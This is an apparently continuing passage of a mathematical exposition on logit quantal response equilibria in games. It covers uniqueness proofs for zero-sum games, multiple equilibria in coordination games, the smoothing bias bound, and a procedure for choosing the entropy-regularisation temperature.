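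$$x=s\!\left(\frac{3y-1}{\tau}\right),\qquad y=s\!\left(\frac{1-3x}{\tau}\right).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first leaves an equation in $x$ alone. Its left side is $x$. Its right side falls as $x$ rises, because a higher $x$ makes player 2's first action less attractive, which lowers $y$, and a lower $y$ makes player 1's first action less attractive. The two sides can therefore be equal for at most one value of $x$.

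We can find the crossing by repeatedly halving an interval. At $\tau=0.1$ the right side is 0.993 when $x=1/3$ and less than 0.0001 when $x=1/2$, so the crossing lies between these values of $x$. Twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth, at $x=0.359$, and the second equation then gives $y=0.314$. At $\tau=1$ the same procedure gives $x=0.522$ and $y=0.362$. This method doesn't work in larger zero-sum games, but NG$_\tau$ is strongly convex, so a standard convex optimiser can find the QRE by minimising it. Many learning algorithms also reach the QRE.

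### Noisy choices and the entropy bonus

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace the QRE to mathematical psychologists of the 1950s, who wanted to explain why people make more mistakes when the difference between two stimuli is small. For example, people asked which of two lights is brighter are seldom wrong if one is much brighter, but do little better than chance if the two are nearly the same. Economists later used similar models for choices among a few discrete options, which they called quantal choices.

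In a game, one player's errors change the payoffs of the other player's actions, so the two players' error rates must be consistent with each other. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defined an equilibrium with this property. Each player chooses actions with probabilities that depend on the actions' expected payoffs, and calculates those payoffs assuming that the opponent chooses in the same way.

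The logit form of the QRE, which uses the softmax, follows from Gumbel noise in the perceived payoffs. Suppose a player perceives the payoff of action $a$ as $q(a)+\tau\varepsilon_a$, where the $\varepsilon_a$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the action with the highest perceived payoff. This is the action with the smallest value of $e^{-q(a)/\tau}e^{-\varepsilon_a}$. Each $e^{-\varepsilon_a}$ is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so the product is exponentially distributed with rate $e^{q(a)/\tau}$. Among independent exponential variables, the probability that a given variable is the smallest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The player therefore picks action $a$ with probability $e^{q(a)/\tau}/\sum_b e^{q(b)/\tau}$, which is the softmax formula.

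The standard deviation of this noise is about $1.28\tau$, or 0.128 at $\tau=0.1$. At the QRE of the small game, player 1's two actions differ in payoff by only 0.058, less than half the standard deviation, so player 1 picks the worse action 36% of the time.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) lists several ways to interpret the noise. It can stand for mistakes in calculating payoffs, or for things the player cares about but the researcher has left out. One can also treat it as a mathematical device for smoothing the best response.

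The same probabilities arise when players see their payoffs perfectly but randomise on purpose, because they receive $\tau$ times the entropy of their strategy on top of the payoff. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, write the QRE in both forms, with noise and with the entropy bonus. The equivalence also holds for other kinds of noise than Gumbel. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, cite three earlier papers that match QREs one to one with the Nash equilibria of a game whose payoffs include a convex penalty. For Gumbel noise, the penalty is minus $\tau$ times the entropy.

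In the noise model, each log-sum-exp term $\tau\log\sum_a e^{q(a)/\tau}$ in NG$_\tau$ is the average perceived payoff of the action that looks best, minus the average of the noise, $0.577\tau$.

Researchers who study learning algorithms often call the QRE the "Nash distribution", a name that comes from work by Leslie and Collins on reinforcement learning in games in the early 2000s. Chen and colleagues use both names. In these algorithms the randomness has a practical purpose, since a player who observes only the payoffs of the actions it takes has to keep trying every action.

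### Can quantal response equilibrium be wrong about people?

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the QRE to data from laboratory games by maximum likelihood, choosing the value of $\lambda=1/\tau$ that made the observed choices most probable. Bland and Turocy (2024) describe such estimation as one of the model's original objectives. Other researchers fitted the QRE to auctions, bargaining, coordination games and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one. If the amounts differ, the player who named the lower one also receives a bonus, which is taken from the other player. At the Nash equilibrium, both name the lowest amount allowed. Goeree and colleagues report that for some sizes of the bonus, the logit QRE puts almost all the probability at the high end of the range.

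Results like this made the QRE popular. Haile and colleagues quote Camerer, Ho and Chong's 2004 claim that it "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash", but object that a good fit in a single game may mean very little. They prove that if the researcher can choose any distribution for the noise, a QRE can match any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has positive probability. This remains true if the noise terms for different actions must be independent or must be identically distributed, but not if they must be both.

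Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single player who chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2. The noise on the worse option is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, and the better option has no noise. The noise averages zero, as the model requires, but the player picks the worse option 90% of the time.

The logit form leaves far less freedom because $\lambda$ is the only number to fit, but it can still be a weak test in particular games. Haile and colleagues discuss a zero-sum game with three actions per player, taken from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper. Once $\lambda$ is above some threshold, the logit QRE gives almost no probability to one of player 1's actions. The other two can then split the remaining probability in almost any proportion, provided that the Nash equilibrium action gets at least half. Much weaker assumptions about the noise would imply the same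 restriction. Many studies also estimated a new $\lambda$ for each version of a game, although one well-known study of the traveler's dilemma used a single noise distribution to explain how behaviour changed with the bonus.

Goeree and colleagues were replying to an earlier draft of this criticism. They accept the mathematics and argue that economically sensible restrictions on the noise solve the problem. They put the restrictions on the choice probabilities directly:

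- Every action has positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly with the expected payoffs.
- Raising one action's expected payoff, with the others held fixed, makes that action more likely.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

The logit form satisfies all four conditions, and the last rules out the player who picks the worse option 90% of the time. Haile and colleagues agree that the conditions are testable, but add that the third is hard to check in a game. Changing one player's payoffs can change the opponent's behaviour, which in turn changes the expected payoffs of all the first player's actions.

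They consider tests that compare several games the most promising, and later work took up that approach. In the published version of their paper (2019), Melo and colleagues test for a QRE without assuming a particular noise distribution, using inequalities that the choice probabilities must satisfy. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) defends the logit form theoretically by proving that any solution concept with three fairly natural properties must consist only of Nash equilibria or only of logit QREs. One property is that an action with a higher expected payoff never gets a lower probability.

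The reply seems right, but it means that how much a good fit tells us depends on how strict the restrictions are. None of this affects the QRE as a target for learning algorithms, because the entropy bonus and $\tau$ are both fixed before anyone computes NG$_\tau$, which leaves no noise distribution to adjust.

### Nash equilibria on a line

The small game has one Nash equilibrium, but adding a single row is enough to give it infinitely many. Let player 1 have a third action that pays −1/3 whatever player 2 does:

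$$R_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&0\\-\tfrac13&-\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value of the game is still −1/3. Player 2 can hold player 1 to −1/3 only with the strategy (1/3, 2/3), since the first row pays more than −1/3 if $y$ is above 1/3 and the second row pays more if $y$ is below it. Player 1 has many more options. If player 1 uses the three actions with probabilities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the expected payoff is at least −1/3 against player 2's first column when $x_2\le 2x_1$, and against the second column when $x_2\ge 2x_1$. Both hold only if $x_2=2x_1$, so the equilibrium strategies of player 1 are

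$$(p,\ 2p,\ 1-3p)\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le p\le\tfrac13 .$$

At $p=1/3$, player 1 ignores the new row and plays as before. At $p=0$, player 1 always plays the new row. For $p$ between 0 and $1/3$, player 1 mixes the earlier strategy with the new row.

In this game, as in every zero-sum game, any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. NG is convex, so its value at a mixture of two strategy pairs is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two pairs. If both pairs are equilibria, those values are zero, and since NG is never negative, it must be zero at the mixture too. The set of equilibria is therefore convex, so it can be a point, a line segment or something of higher dimension, but not two isolated points. Each player's expected payoff is the same at every equilibrium, so neither player prefers one to another.

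NG is zero everywhere on the segment, but NG$_\tau$ varies along it. At $\tau=0.1$, NG$_\tau$ is 0.116 at the equilibrium with $p=0$ and 0.052 at the one with $p=1/3$. Player 1 is indifferent between all three rows at both equilibria, so the difference comes from the entropy of player 1's strategy, which is zero at $p=0$ because that strategy is pure. The unique QRE at this temperature is (0.244, 0.411, 0.345) for player 1 and (0.316, 0.684) for player 2. As the temperature falls, the QRE approaches a single point on the segment.

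### Why a solution exists

Consider the rule that takes any pair of strategies and replaces each with the smoothed best response to the other:

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\sigma_\tau(R_1\pi_2),\ \sigma_\tau(R_2\pi_1)\big).$$

A QRE is a pair that this rule leaves unchanged. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. The set of all strategy pairs is closed, bounded and convex, and the rule is continuous because softmax probabilities vary continuously with the payoffs, so at least one QRE exists.

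The argument would fail for ordinary best responses, because they are not continuous. In the small game, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, player 1's best response is always a pure strategy, but no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, so the best-response map would have no fixed point.

This proof does not depend on how the two players' payoffs are related, so every finite game has at least one QRE at every positive temperature. Every QRE has full support, meaning that every action has positive probability. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no action at a QRE can be more than $e^{2/\tau}$ times as likely as another action of the same player.

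### Uniqueness from convexity

In a zero-sum game, NG$_\tau$ is strongly convex, so its value halfway between two different pairs of strategies is less than the average of its values at the two pairs. If the game had two different QREs, NG$_\tau$ would be zero at both and therefore negative at the midpoint. But NG$_\tau$ is never negative, so the game has at most one QRE.

The convexity of NG$_\tau$ relies on the zero-sum property, which makes the players' current payoffs cancel. In any other game the payoffs leave an extra term, which can make NG$_\tau$ non-convex and allow it to reach zero at several pairs of strategies.

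Faizal and colleagues give essentially this proof but use the zero-sum property at a different step. They start from the expression with two log-sum-exp terms and two entropy terms, which is strictly convex whatever the payoffs are. They then need the zero-sum property to show that this expression equals $\tau$ times the sum of the KL divergences, and so is zero exactly at a QRE.

Strict convexity proves that there is at most one QRE, but not that one exists. A strictly convex function can have its minimum above zero, as $z^2+1$ does, so we need Brouwer's theorem to show that NG$_\tau$ reaches zero.

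### Uniqueness by subtraction

Another proof of uniqueness doesn't use the gap. It is slightly longer, but it shows what happens in games that aren't zero-sum. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* uses this proof for a class of games with many players, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) also has a uniqueness result for that class.

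Let $\pi$ and $\rho$ be two QREs of the same game. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

$$\tau\log\pi_i(a)=(R_i\pi_{-i})(a)-\text{a constant},$$

where the constant is the same for all of player $i$'s actions. Subtracting the corresponding equation for $\rho$ gives

$$\tau\big(\log\pi_i(a)-\log\rho_i(a)\big)=\big(R_i(\pi_{-i}-\rho_{-i})\big)(a)+c_i .$$

Now multiply both sides by $\pi_i(a)-\rho_i(a)$ and add up over the actions. The constant $c_i$ disappears, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The left side becomes $\tau$ times the sum of two KL divergences, from $\pi_i$ to $\rho_i$ and from $\rho_i$ to $\pi_i$. Both are finite because every action has positive probability at a QRE. Write $d_i=\pi_i-\rho_i$ for the difference between player $i$'s two strategies. Adding the equations for the two players gives

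$$\tau\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\rho_i)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\|\pi_i)\Big]=d_1^\top(R_1+R_2^\top)\,d_2 .$$

The argument so far holds for any payoffs. In a zero-sum game, $R_1+R_2^\top$ is zero, so the right side is zero. The four divergences on the left can't be negative, so all of them are zero, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the same pair.

The proof also works if the two players have different temperatures. The two players' divergences then have different positive weights, but the weighted sum is still zero. A zero-sum game therefore has only one QRE even if one player is careful and the other is very erratic.

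### Three solutions in a coordination game

Now take a game in which the players want the same thing. Each has two actions, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The game has three Nash equilibria: both always play the first action, both always play the second, or each tosses a coin to choose. The first two pay each player 1 and the third pays 1/2, so here it matters which equilibrium the players reach. The set of equilibria isn't convex either. Halfway between the first and third equilibria, both players choose the first action with probability 3/4. Each then earns 0.625 but could earn 0.75 by always choosing the first action, so the Nash gap is 0.25.

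Each player's first action earns $2y-1$ or $2x-1$ more than the second, so the QRE equations are

$$x=s\!\left(\frac{2y-1}{\tau}\right),\qquad y=s\!\left(\frac{2x-1}{\tau}\right).$$

Both right sides are now increasing functions. If $x$ were larger than $y$, the equations would make $y$ larger than $x$, so the two must be equal. That leaves $x=s((2x-1)/\tau)$. One solution is always $x=1/2$, where the right side has slope $1/(2\tau)$. If $\tau$ is at least 1/2, this slope is at most 1 and there is no other solution. If $\tau$ is below 1/2, the right side is steeper than the left at $x=1/2$ but flattens out before it reaches 0 or 1, so there are two more solutions.

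At $\tau=0.25$ the three solutions are 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979. NG$_\tau$ is zero at all three and positive between them. For example, it is 0.032 when both players choose the first action with probability 3/4. Each player's expected payoff is 0.96 at the outer two QREs and 0.5 at the middle one.

Here the equation from the subtraction proof holds for two different solutions. The four divergences between the two outer QREs sum to 14.7, so the left side is $0.25\times14.7=3.67$, and the right side is also 3.67. Each player's change of strategy makes the other player's change more worthwhile, which is enough to support two separate solutions.

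When a game has several QREs, the outcome can also depend on past temperatures. Yang and colleagues study a coordination game in which player 1 gets 10 if both choose their first action and 5 if both choose their second, while player 2 gets 2 and 4. With temperatures of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, one QRE has player 1 choosing the first action with probability 0.05. If the players start there and player 1's temperature slowly rises to 5, only one QRE remains. When the temperature returns to 1, player 1 chooses the first action with probability 0.997 instead of 0.05. Yang and colleagues propose using this effect, for example through a temporary tax, to move players from a bad equilibrium to a good one. In their two-action coordination games, the extra QREs almost always appear in pairs as the temperature falls, one stable and one unstable.

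*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes the set of QREs as a graph with a main branch that starts from uniform play at infinite temperature. In the matching game, this branch stays at 1/2 at every temperature. An algorithm that followed it to zero temperature would end at the coin-tossing equilibrium, which is the worst of the game's three equilibria.

### Why a high temperature restores uniqueness

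The subtraction proof also gives a temperature above which no game can have two QREs. A KL divergence is at least half the square of the total absolute difference between two distributions, so the two divergences for player $i$ add up to at least $\|d_i\|_1^2$, where $\|d_i\|_1$ is that total difference. If $M$ is the largest absolute entry of $R_1+R_2^\top$, the right side of the equation is at most $M\|d_1\|_1\|d_2\|_1$, which is at most $\tfrac M2(\|d_1\|_1^2+\|d_2\|_1^2)$. Putting these together,

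$$\tau\big(\|d_1\|_1^2+\|d_2\|_1^2\big)\ \le\ \frac M2\big(\|d_1\|_1^2+\|d_2\|_1^2\big).$$

If $\tau > M/2$, this is possible only when both differences are zero. The entries of each $d_i$ add up to zero, so we can subtract a constant from every entry of $R_1+R_2^\top$ before finding $M$. In the matching game, $R_1+R_2^\top$ has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Subtracting 1 leaves entries of 1 and −1, so $M=1$ and the QRE is unique above $\tau=1/2$, which is exactly where the extra solutions disappear.

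For payoffs between −1 and 1, $M$ is at most 2, so any two-player game has a unique QRE if $\tau$ is above 1. A nearly zero-sum game has a small $M$, so its QRE is unique even at low temperatures. For example, if the two players' payoffs always add up to between −0.02 and 0.02, any temperature above 0.01 guarantees a unique QRE.

Another explanation is that at high temperatures the smoothed best response is a contraction, as Faizal and colleagues note. A contraction is a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor below 1. It can't have two fixed points, because it would have to leave them where they are and also bring them closer together. The softmax of $q/\tau$ responds less to changes in the payoffs as $\tau$ rises. With payoffs between −1 and 1, if the opponent's strategy changes by a total of $\delta$, a player's smoothed best response changes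 by at most $\delta/\tau$, so the map is a contraction whenever $\tau$ is above 1. One can then find the QRE by applying the map repeatedly.

The QRE is unique if the map is a contraction, but this condition is not necessary. In the small game the QRE is unique at every temperature, even though the map is far from a contraction at $\tau=0.1$. If both players start by tossing a coin and repeatedly switch to their exact smoothed best responses, they soon cycle through the four pairs of nearly pure strategies, much as in the original loop of best responses. Algorithms for low temperatures avoid this by moving only part of the way towards the smoothed best responses at each step. Faizal and colleagues concentrate on low temperatures because they use the QRE to approximate a Nash equilibrium, and the approximation is poor when $\tau$ is large.

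Emerson Melo gives a more general condition in *On the uniqueness of quantal response equilibria* (2022). As *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) states it, a game has a unique QRE if the game with the entropy bonus is strongly monotone. For two players this means that there is some $\alpha>0$ such that, for any two pairs of full-support strategies,

$$d_1^\top(R_1+R_2^\top)\,d_2-\tau\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\rho_i)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_i\|\pi_i)\Big]\ \le\ -\alpha\,\|\pi-\rho\|^2 .$$

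If there were two QREs, the left side would be zero by the equation from the subtraction proof, so the two would have to coincide. The first term measures how much the players' changes of strategy reinforce each other, and the second measures how strongly the entropy bonus opposes those changes. Raising $\tau$ strengthens this opposition without changing the first term, so a high enough temperature makes the condition hold in any game. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) cites a related result that learning dynamics converge to a single QRE in any finite game if the temperature is high enough.

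In a zero-sum game, there is no reinforcement for the entropy to overcome. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) makes the same point using variational inequalities, a general framework for equilibrium problems. The payoffs alone make the game monotone, which is strong monotonicity with $\alpha=0$, and any amount of entropy makes it strongly monotone. The QRE is therefore unique for every positive $\tau$, so we can lower $\tau$ as far as necessary to bring the QRE close to a Nash equilibrium. In the matching game, a zero regularised gap no longer identifies a single pair of strategies once $\tau$ falls below 1/2.

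## Choosing the regularisation parameter for a required accuracy

Lowering the temperature brings the QRE closer to a Nash equilibrium, but most algorithms then take longer to reach the QRE, especially if the players learn from sampled payoffs. The best temperature is therefore usually the highest one that gives the required accuracy. To find it, we need to know how far the Nash gap can exceed the regularised gap.

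Let $M_i$ be the largest entry of player $i$'s payoff vector $q_i$. In the smoothed best response $\sigma_i$, the action with that payoff has probability $1/\sum_a e^{(q_i(a)-M_i)/\tau}$. The log-sum-exp term in NG$_\tau$ therefore equals $M_i-\tau\log\max_a\sigma_i(a)$. NG has $M_i$ alone in that place and no entropy term, so

$$\mathrm{NG}=\mathrm{NG}_\tau+\tau\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[H(\pi_i)+\log\max_a\sigma_i(a)\Big].$$

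This holds for any pair of strategies, whether or not the game is zero-sum. The largest of $m_i$ probabilities is at least $1/m_i$ and at most 1, so its logarithm is between $-\log m_i$ and 0. Putting in these two extremes gives a bound in each direction:

$$\mathrm{NG}\ \le\ \mathrm{NG}_\tau+\tau\sum_i H(\pi_i)\ \le\ \mathrm{NG}_\tau+2\tau\log m,$$

$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau\ \le\ \mathrm{NG}+\tau\sum_i\big(\log m_i-H(\pi_i)\big).$$

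As before, $m$ is the larger of the two players' action counts. For the two coin-tossers in the small game at $\tau=0.1$, the first bound is 0.363 + 0.139 = 0.502, and NG is 0.500. The second bound is exact at the Nash equilibrium, because all actions give the same payoff there and the smoothed best responses are uniform. At that equilibrium it gives 0.011, the value in the earlier table.

NG$_\tau$ can be larger or smaller than NG. It is at least as large as NG when both players use pure strategies, because their entropies are zero, and at most as large when both play uniformly. A small regularised gap is therefore most misleading when the strategies are close to uniform.

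### The Nash gap that remains at the QRE

At the QRE, NG$_\tau$ is zero and each player's strategy is its own smoothed best response, so the identity becomes

$$\mathrm{NG}(\pi^*_\tau)=\tau\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[H(\pi_i)+\log\max_a\pi_i(a)\Big],$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two strategies of the QRE. This remaining Nash gap is the smoothing bias. Chen and colleagues give that name to the term $2\tau\log m$, which is an upper bound on it. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, prove the formula one player at a time, for any number of players, each with their own temperature.

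In the small game at $\tau=0.1$, player 1's entropy is 0.653 and the logarithm of the larger probability is −0.445, so their sum is 0.208. For player 2 the sum is 0.622 − 0.377 = 0.245. Multiplying the total of 0.453 by 0.1 gives the Nash gap of 0.045 found earlier. At $\tau=0.01$ the same calculation gives 0.0046. The bounds $2\tau\log m$ are 0.139 and 0.0139, about three times the actual gaps.

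The factor of three arises because a softmax gives equal probabilities to actions with equal payoffs, so it chooses the second action twice as often as the first only if the second pays $\tau\log2$ more. Near the equilibrium (1/3, 2/3), each player therefore chooses the worse action a third of the time, losing $\tau\log2$ each time. The two players' average losses add up to $\tfrac23\tau\log2$, or about $0.46\tau$, which is a third of $2\tau\log2$.

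The same reasoning shows when the bias is much smaller. As $\tau$ falls, the bias divided by $\tau$ approaches the sum of $H(p)+\log\max_i p_i$ over the two strategies $p$ that the QRE approaches. Each strategy's contribution is at least zero, and it is zero only if the strategy is uniform over the actions it uses, as every pure strategy is. The table compares the small game with two games in which the bias is not proportional to $\tau$.

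| Game | Strategies the QRE approaches | Bias at $\tau=0.1$ | Bias at $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small game | (1/3, 2/3) for both players | 0.045 | 0.0046 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | uniform for both players | 0 | 0 |
| First action always better by 1/2 | first action for both players | 0.0067 | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ |

In rock-paper-scissors the QRE is uniform at every temperature, so even $\tau=10$ causes no error. In the third game, player 1's payoffs are

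$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and each player earns 1/2 more from the first action than from the second, whatever the opponent does. A player then chooses the second action with probability $1/(1+e^{1/(2\tau)})$, which falls exponentially as $\tau$ falls. The same happens at any strict pure equilibrium, meaning one where each player would lose by switching to any other action.

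Chen and colleagues demonstrate the bias by simulation in a game where player 1's payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}N&1&-1\\-1&0&1\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

They ran their learning algorithm 100 times for 2,000 rounds, and the Nash gap settled at a higher value at higher temperatures. Their intuitive explanation is that a softmax never gives an action zero probability, whereas a Nash equilibrium can. This effect accounts for only a small part of the bias at low temperatures. With $N=10$, for example, the Nash equilibrium strategies are (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (0, 2/3, 1/3). Player 1's third action has an expected payoff 1 lower than the other two, so at the QRE for $\tau=0.1$ player 1 chooses it with probability below 1/10,000. Nearly all the bias, which is again about $0.46\tau$, arises because the two actions each player uses in equilibrium have unequal probabilities.

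### The worst case over all games

Someone choosing $\tau$ for an unfamiliar game doesn't know which of these cases applies. Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*, prove that the worst-case bias over all $M\times N$ games is of order $\tau(\log M+\log N)$. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a general rule can improve only the constant. They state their results for the Nikaido–Isoda error, another name for the Nash gap.

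The proof reduces the game to two separate problems. Each is to find how much payoff a single player can lose by responding to a fixed payoff vector with a softmax instead of the best action. The reduction is easy to justify for finite games. At a QRE each player responds with a softmax to some payoff vector, so neither player's loss can exceed the worst loss over all payoff vectors.

*DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language models, gives a short proof that this worst loss is at most $\tau\log m$. The softmax maximises payoff plus $\tau$ times entropy, so its total is at least that of the best pure action, which has zero entropy. The payoff it loses is therefore no more than its entropy bonus, which is at most $\tau\log m$.

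The lower bound comes from a game in which player 1's payoff is $f(a)-g(b)$, where $a$ is player 1's action and $b$ is player 2's. Player 2's choice shifts all of player 1's payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect player 1's softmax, and likewise player 1's choice doesn't affect player 2's. The game is therefore two single-player problems, and we can choose $f$ and $g$ to make both losses as large as possible.

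The loss is largest when one action has a slightly higher payoff than the other $m-1$, whose payoffs are equal. Maximising the loss over the size of this difference gives $\tau W((m-1)/e)$ per player, where $W(z)$ is the number $w$ that solves $we^w=z$. The table shows the worst bias for both players together.

| Actions per player | Worst possible bias | $2\tau\log m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.56\tau$ | $1.39\tau$ |
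| 10 | $2.20\tau$ | $4.61\tau$ |
| 1,000 | $8.84\tau$ | $13.8\tau$ |

The lead that produces the largest bias depends on the temperature. With ten actions at $\tau=0.01$, it is 0.021. The player loses less from each wrong action when the lead is smaller, and plays wrong actions less often when it is larger. If we lower the temperature further in this same game, the bias becomes exponentially small, as in the third game of the earlier table. The lower bound therefore means that every temperature has some bad game, but which game is bad depends on the temperature.

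When players choose from a continuous range of actions, $\log m$ is infinite and the simple bound is useless. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, proved that the bias is still at most of order $\tau$, up to logarithmic factors, if the payoffs are smooth enough. Their bound replaces $1/m$ with the volume of a small ball of actions. If the payoff changes little within a ball around the best action, a softmax strategy that spreads its probability over that ball loses little payoff.

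Nguyen and colleagues sharpen this for actions on a torus, a space without edges. Let $d$ be the total dimension of the two players' action spaces. If the payoff difference between two actions is at most a constant times the distance between them raised to the power $\alpha$, the worst-case bias is at least of order $d\tau/\alpha$. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of about $\log(1/\tau)$, and it is not known whether that factor is necessary.

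A more precise result holds for smooth payoffs. If each player's equilibrium strategy uses only finitely many actions and the payoff function curves downwards around each of them, the bias is $d\tau/2$ plus a term of order $\tau^2$. Near a smooth peak the payoff is roughly quadratic, so the softmax is approximately a normal distribution centred on the peak. A sharper peak increases the payoff lost from a given deviation but also narrows the distribution. These two effects cancel, leaving an average loss of $\tau/2$ per dimension.

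The result is also useful for finite games whose actions are points on a scale. Suppose a player chooses one of 1,000 evenly spaced prices. The general bound on that player's loss is $6.9\tau$, but the loss is about $0.5\tau$ if the payoff has a single smooth peak well inside the range and the prices are closely spaced compared with the width of the softmax around that peak. A finer grid raises the bound but hardly changes the loss.

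### A procedure for setting the temperature

The inequality $\mathrm{NG}\le\mathrm{NG}_\tau+2\tau\log m$ has one term for unfinished learning and one for regularisation. The standard approach gives each of them half of the permitted error:

1. Choose the largest acceptable Nash gap, ε.
2. Fix the payoff scale, and express ε and $\tau$ in the same units as the payoffs.
3. Set $\tau=\varepsilon/(4\log m)$, so that $2\tau\log m=\varepsilon/2$.
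4. Run the algorithm until NG$_\tau$ is at most ε/2.
5. Compute NG for the strategies it returns.

Suppose that both players have ten actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the permitted Nash gap ε is 0.1. Since $\log 10=2.303$, the temperature is $\tau=0.1/(4\times 2.303)=0.0109$. Once NG$_\tau$ is below 0.05, NG is guaranteed to be below 0.1. If the payoffs in the same game instead lie between −20 and 20 chips and the permitted gap is 2 chips, then $\tau$ is 0.217 chips. A temperature of 0.0109 chips would also be accurate enough, but it is 20 times lower than necessary.

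Cen and colleagues use a slightly different rule, $\tau=\varepsilon/(4(\log m_1+\log m_2))$, which gives half the temperature of the rule above when both players have the same number of actions. They allow ε/2 for the effect of entropy, but by the inequality above, it is at most ε/4 at this temperature.

*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (Tatarenko and Etesami, 2025) gives the rule $\tau\le\varepsilon/\log m$, which allows 0.043 in the example. This is four times the previous limit because the rule bounds each player's gain by ε instead of the sum of the gains, and because it assumes that the players reach a QRE exactly. The rule doesn't require a zero-sum game, but it applies to every QRE and doesn't determine which one the players reach. In the matching game from the previous section, ε = 0.1 gives $\tau\le0.144$, and the game has three QREs at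 that temperature.

Splitting the error evenly is convenient but not always efficient. For the algorithms of Cen and colleagues, which use exact payoff vectors, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$ but only with the logarithm of the required accuracy in NG$_\tau$. It therefore makes sense to allot most of the permitted error to the bias, which allows a higher temperature $\tau$. In the ten-action example, their convergence bound gives about 1,800 steps for the even split. Allowing 0.09 for the bias and 0.01 for unfinished learning raises $\tau$ to 0.0195 and lowers the number of steps to about 1,100. With noisy payoffs, reducing NG$_\tau$ takes more steps, so a more even split may be better.

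The last step of the procedure is important because the guarantee is usually pessimistic. At $\tau=0.0109$, the worst possible bias for ten actions is 0.024, less than half of the 0.05 set aside for it. In the small game with ε = 0.1, the rule gives $\tau=0.036$, but the bias is only 0.045 even at $\tau=0.1$. Someone solving many similar games can measure NG on a few of them and raise $\tau$ accordingly. They can also stop as soon as NG is below ε, even if NG$_\tau$ is still above ε/2.

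When NG is too high, a large NG$_\tau$ means that the algorithm needs more steps or a better step size. If NG$_\tau$ is close to zero, more steps won't help and the temperature has to come down. If NG$_\tau$ is below ε/2 and NG is above ε, the code must contain a mistake, because the inequality rules this out. The program may, for example, have rescaled the payoffs for one score but not the other.

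### Should the temperature stay fixed?

For a known ε, a fixed temperature is the simplest choice. The QRE then stays the same throughout the run, and values of NG$_\tau$ from different steps are comparable. Cen and colleagues prove that their algorithms reach a Nash gap of ε in a number of steps proportional to the largest payoff divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors, even if the game has several Nash equilibria. However, running the algorithm longer does not remove the bias.

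Lowering the temperature in stages removes this limit. The algorithm first learns at a high temperature, where progress is fast, and each later stage starts from the result of the previous one. In the small game, if the players reach the QRE at $\tau=0.1$ and the temperature is then halved to $\tau=0.05$, their regularised gap at the new temperature is 0.005. It is 0.431 for players who start by choosing each action with equal probability.

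Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analyse two schedules for lowering $\tau$ in games with several states. One keeps $\tau$ constant for a while and then cuts it by a fixed factor, and the other lowers it a little at every step. With the first, the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gradient steps to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. With the second, the error after $k$ steps is of order $k^{-1/3}$. In both cases, making the error ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many steps.

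These rates are worse than those of Cen and colleagues, but that isn't evidence against lowering the temperature, because Zeng and colleagues study plain gradient steps and Cen and colleagues study a more elaborate method. Cen and colleagues say that a decreasing schedule may be preferable in practice and that they kept $\tau$ fixed for simplicity. A more serious limitation is that Zeng and colleagues assume every action's probability in the QRE stays above some positive constant however low the temperature gets. This assumption fails whenever the QRE approaches an equilibrium that leaves an action unused, as in the third game of the earlier table.

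The third option keeps the temperature fixed and changes the strategy that the regularisation pulls each player towards. The KL divergence from a strategy to the uniform strategy is $\log m$ minus the entropy, so the entropy bonus equals, up to a constant, a penalty of $\tau$ times that divergence. We can replace the uniform strategy with any reference strategy $\rho_i$. Player $i$'s smoothed best response then gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $\rho_i(a)e^{q_i(a)/\tau}$. If the reference strategies form a Nash equilibrium, every action a player uses has the highest payoff, so this formula returns the reference unchanged and the bias is zero at any temperature.

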